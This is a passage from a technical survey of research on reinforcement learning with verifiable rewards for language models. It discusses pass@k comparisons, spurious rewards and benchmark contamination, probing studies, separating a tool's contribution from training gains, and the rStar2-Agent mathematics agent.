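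Yue and colleagues tried several ways to avoid the loss. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem in training instead of 8 helped slightly. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the difference. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages the trained model from moving away from the base model, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

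They also compared six update rules, including PPO and GRPO. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if RLVR can only make a model solve more often the problems it could already solve, these models still had a lot of room to improve.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, stayed clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Imitating a teacher can give a model solutions that it would not have found by sampling.

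### Lucky answers and longer training

When k is large, a model is more likely to get a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the correct answer at least once in 1,024 tries for 64% of the problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model to check each solution's reasoning several times, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model trained from it in *DAPO*.

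The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its lead was much less clear on MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, where the base model also soon found sound solutions, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can favor sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and q the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

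sound reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −q(α − β)/σ

With q = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.48 and σ is 0.50. The average advantage is then +0.84 for sound reasoning and −0.56 for flawed reasoning. The update makes sound reasoning more common whenever α > β.

This argument is compatible with sharpening, because sound reasoning can become more frequent on the training problems without the model solving any that it never solved before. The reply based on lucky answers also has two weaknesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to GSM8K problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it had solved, and for five out of six on AIME 2024. Luck also can't easily explain their programming results, which showed the same crossover, since a program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by accident.

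But the crossover does not always occur. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, a 2025 NVIDIA project, which reported that training raised pass@k for k up to 1,024 and gave the model a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench. They also cite ProRL, another 2025 project, which used unusually long training. Its developers reported new reasoning patterns, though they too saw some loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered too narrow a range of tasks and stopped before the model had really begun to explore.

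Yue and colleagues' result seems to describe common training recipes in 2025, not a limit on reinforcement learning itself. They suggest the same, and name longer training, better exploration and multi-turn interaction with an environment as possible ways to overcome the limits of those recipes.

### Looking for the change inside the model

If training mostly changes which solutions a model chooses, its internal representation of a problem may hardly change. Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested one version of this idea in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, using GSM8K problems and 13 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-1B.

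The researchers planted errors in correct solutions, for instance by adding 3 to a number in an early step. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to detect whether a solution contained such an error. The probes' AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, a smaller spread than the uncertainty in each estimate. The AUC was also flat for two other kinds of error.

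The method did detect change at the final answer, where a probe trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones reached an AUC of 0.93. At the reasoning steps, the probe did little better than guessing. This fits Du and colleagues' evidence that training had its largest internal effects near the output.

However, the first checkpoint came after 200 training steps. Most of the internal change in Du and colleagues' experiment happened in the first 50 steps, so a similar early change in this model would have gone unnoticed. A probe also shows only that information about an error is present, so it could miss the model learning to use that information better.

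The paper's pass@k results don't settle the dispute either. Between the first and last checkpoints, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The range of solvable problems did not shrink, but the increase in pass@256 is only three problems out of 128.

*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) reports that GRPO made models carry out the steps of a solution more consistently, with fewer low-level errors, but did not improve their planning or correct gaps in their mathematical knowledge. Before training, merely changing "unit" to "block" could determine whether a model solved a problem.

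Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning has more effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from *REASONING GYM*. They cut the model's reasoning short at different points and checked how much its answer changed. If the model gives the same answer from the start, the reasoning that follows has little influence on it.

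By this measure, the reasoning became less important on 19 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where it mattered very little by the end of training, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The reasoning reliably became more important on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. So for some of the smaller accuracy gains, the model got better at the task without improving the reasoning that people can read.

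### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

A model that already has an ability may not need correct rewards to start showing it. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The Qwen2.5-Math models also made large gains when rewarded for wrong answers, or for any answer in the right format, such as a box.

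These gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen2.5-Math.

A model shouldn't learn anything on average from a random reward, because a given piece of text receives positive and negative advantages equally often. One explanation for why its score can still rise is that clipping upsets this balance. The upper limit doesn't restrict increases for a token that is already very likely, but the lower limit still stops decreases, so likely tokens become likelier over many updates. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, even without an interpreter, and this habit helps it with mathematics, so strengthening it would raise the model's score.

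Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's technical report acknowledges that the similarity between MATH's training and validation problems may have led to contamination.

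*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when the rewards were correct. With random or incorrect rewards, it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the format. The model trained with correct rewards also did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Training therefore did more than make the usual answer more reliable, though 16 attempts are too few to establish what the untrained model could reach.

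In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned increasing probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but decreasing probability to the full text of problem and answer. Llama didn't show this pattern. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to a few middle layers, where strengthening or weakening particular neurons raised or lowered the model's performance on contaminated problems.

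Yan and colleagues also used LiveMathBench, which they consider free of leaked problems, as a control. Accuracy on it rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suggest that this smaller gain comes from format and from abilities the model already had.

Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains from uninformative rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and judged the effect of clipping too small to matter. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task but not on others, and suggests that the result depends on how well the model already handles the task.

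Newer experiments with OLMo-2 also suggest that the effect of training depends partly on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) assigned rewards by coin toss and found that one starting checkpoint changed more than another, even when both trained on identical rollouts and rewards. Training on strings of random tokens also had a different effect when an instruction to solve a math problem came before them. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behavior, such as a clear answer format, and some random updates then happen to reinforce it.

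This suggests a simple check on the benchmark, which is to repeat the training with random rewards. In the MATH-500 experiment, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Without such a control, a Qwen model's result on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier.

### Separating the tool from the model

For an agent with a tool, a higher score may mean that the model uses the tool better or that it has become better at the task in general. Distinguishing these takes four scores, for the model before and after training, each with and without the tool. The numbers below are invented:

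| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Benefit of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| After training | 55% | 62% | 7 points |

The agent with its tool has gained 20 points. Of these, 15 also appear when the tool is off, and the other five come from a larger benefit of the tool:

gain with the tool = gain without the tool + change in the tool's benefit

Measuring the tool's value in the test alone requires switching it off in the same trained model. Xue and colleagues' earlier comparison, with and without Python, used two separately trained models, so it also measures the value of having the tool during training.

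Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, made the four-way comparison throughout training. Their tool enlarges part of an image and doesn't run code. They used GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not previously learned to use this tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had.

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL did worse with the tool, averaging 42.2% with it and 48.4% without it. Qwen3-VL did better with the tool, scoring 61.2% with it and 53.0% without it. After training, Qwen2.5-VL reached 63.6% and Qwen3-VL reached 68.1% without the tool, so each had gained about 15 points that didn't depend on using it.

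Ma and colleagues added up the size of each kind of change over training, counting decreases as well as increases. Changes in the tool's benefit made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL the tool's benefit shrank, because the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

To see why, they looked at individual questions. A tool helps when the model gets a question right that it would have missed on its own, and does harm when the model misses one it would have got right. Harm can occur even without a call, because the tool's description in the prompt can distract the model. During training the harm fell steadily in both models, but the help leveled off in Qwen2.5-VL and declined in Qwen3-VL, so the models had mainly learned to avoid mistakes caused by the tool.

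That is partly because a model that solves more questions without the tool leaves fewer for the tool to help with, and those are the hardest. Ma and colleagues therefore also tracked the questions that each model had failed at the start. As training went on, the tool helped each model solve more of these, but not more of the ones it still couldn't solve without the tool.

Among the remaining Qwen2.5-VL failures that were examined, the model should have used the tool in 82 of 100 cases without a call. In 99 cases with a call, it enlarged the wrong area 52 times, and 37 times it had the right area in view but still answered wrongly.

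Training both models again with no tool produced almost the same accuracy without the tool, 64.4% and 67.8%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require tool use during training.

These proportions may not apply to code agents. Enlarging an image gives the model a clearer view of what it has already received, while an interpreter can carry out computations that the model can't do reliably in text. The tool could therefore account for a much larger share of the gain in code agents.

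### What an interpreter adds in theory

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that an interpreter enlarges what a model can produce. It starts from a theorem that a text-only model can produce no output after RLVR that it could not produce before, because training reinforces only text that the model has sampled.

A language model gives every possible text some nonzero probability, so the paper also uses a practical version that ignores anything below a chosen threshold. For example, a model multiplying two 40-digit numbers without an interpreter might get every digit right so rarely that the probability falls below any useful threshold. With an interpreter, it only has to write a short multiplication to get the exact product into the rollout, so a practically impossible rollout becomes easy to produce.

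The paper also argues that some methods that are possible in principle without a tool are out of reach within any realistic length limit. Testing ten million cases in text would take a model 100 million tokens, even at only ten tokens per case, while writing a Python loop to do it takes a few dozen.

Both arguments are convincing, but they concern the tool, not the training. The untrained model gets the same larger range once it has an interpreter. To find out whether reinforcement learning adds anything more, researchers have to compare the trained and untrained models when both have the tool.

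Zhai, Shao and colleagues did this with a search tool in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, then varied the number of attempts and the number of searches per attempt. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence, as in "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" More attempts can't make up for a missing second search, because the agent doesn't know whom to look up until the first search returns the director's name.

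On 100 such questions, with 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the untrained model solved 77 and the trained one solved 81, having gained five questions and lost one. With a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse, at 33.5% against 36.3%. This reverses the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

The evidence that the model can do more after training is thin. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. An agent that solves a question in 2% of attempts also has a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so the model may have been able to solve some of the five questions before training. Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that training shifted the model toward search strategies it already had. The model did not learn to use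 longer chains of searches, and both models leveled off at two.

Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73 of the 100. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the imitation model couldn't, and missed only one that the imitation model could solve. Imitation also made the agent's searches much less varied, with about 15 different sequences in 64 attempts instead of 40. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested gave a contrasting result, but it had learned from a powerful reasoner's long solutions, while the imitation model here learned from 200 constructed examples.

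### rStar2-Agent as a test case

rStar2-Agent, the mathematics agent of Shang and colleagues, makes an unusually good test of whether a large gain can come from format alone, because its developers taught the format first. The cold start used 165,000 examples of function calling and code, 30,000 of following instructions and 27,000 chat conversations. It deliberately left out extended reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems followed in three stages.

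| Point in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| After the cold start | 3.3% | 0% |
| Step 300, responses of up to 8,000 tokens | 72.1% | 64.2% |
| Step 385, up to 12,000 tokens | 77.0% | 64.8% |
| Step 510, after training on harder problems only | 80.6% | 69.8% |

The cold-start model scored 57.4% on MATH-500, so the answer extractor could read at least that share of its responses there. If it could read the same share on AIME 2024, and the unreadable responses were right as often as the readable ones, a perfect extractor would have raised the score from 3.3% to about 6%. Format can't account for the other 75 points or so.

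The starting score makes the improvement look larger than it was. The cold start had taught the model to give short responses (about 1,000 tokens early in training) and had lowered its MATH-500 score from 62.0%. By the last stage, its responses averaged about 8,000 tokens. Some of the gain came from letting the model think at length again, which its base model may have been well prepared to do. The official Qwen3-14B, which shares that base model, scores 79.3% on AIME 2024.

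The gain also doesn't show that the model can solve problems that were previously out of reach. Shang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of the 30 problems, so 3.3% means 16 correct answers out of 480, but this average doesn't show how the correct answers were spread across problems. If the model had a 3.3% chance on every problem, its pass@256 would have been close to 100%, and reinforcement learning could have reached 80.6% purely by sharpening. If all 16 correct answers came from one problem, the model may have been able to solve very few of the 30.

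Python seems to have helped. The best result Shang and colleagues cite for the same base model without tools is 50.4% on AIME 2024, after 2,000 steps of DAPO-style training. Their agent passed that score within 300 steps. But the two projects also differ in training data and cold start, so the 30-point difference doesn't isolate the tool's contribution. Testing the finished agent with its interpreter switched off would show how much it depends on Python.

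The improvement carried over to some tasks but not others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 42.1% to 60.9%, although the training contained only mathematics. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, it fell from 63.1% to 60.8%. The agent became far better at solving problems with Python but, if anything, slightly worse at calling other tools.

Accuracy peaked at step 510, and when Shang and colleagues continued training, both the model and its reward collapsed. They tried a higher temperature, longer responses, up to 20 turns instead of 10, a looser upper clip and a fresh optimizer, but none of these helped. They hypothesize that the model had reached the limit of what it acquired in pretraining, and cite Yue and colleagues in support.

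A limit of that kind would explain why accuracy stopped rising but not why it fell, since a model with nothing left to learn should level off. The collapse looks more like the instabilities seen in other tool-using agents. A KL penalty can delay such instabilities, but Shang and colleagues had removed it. Measuring pass@256 at the cold start and again at step 510 would test their hypothesis. If the agent at its peak still failed on many problems that the cold-start model could sometimes solve, it had not reached the limit of its pretraining.
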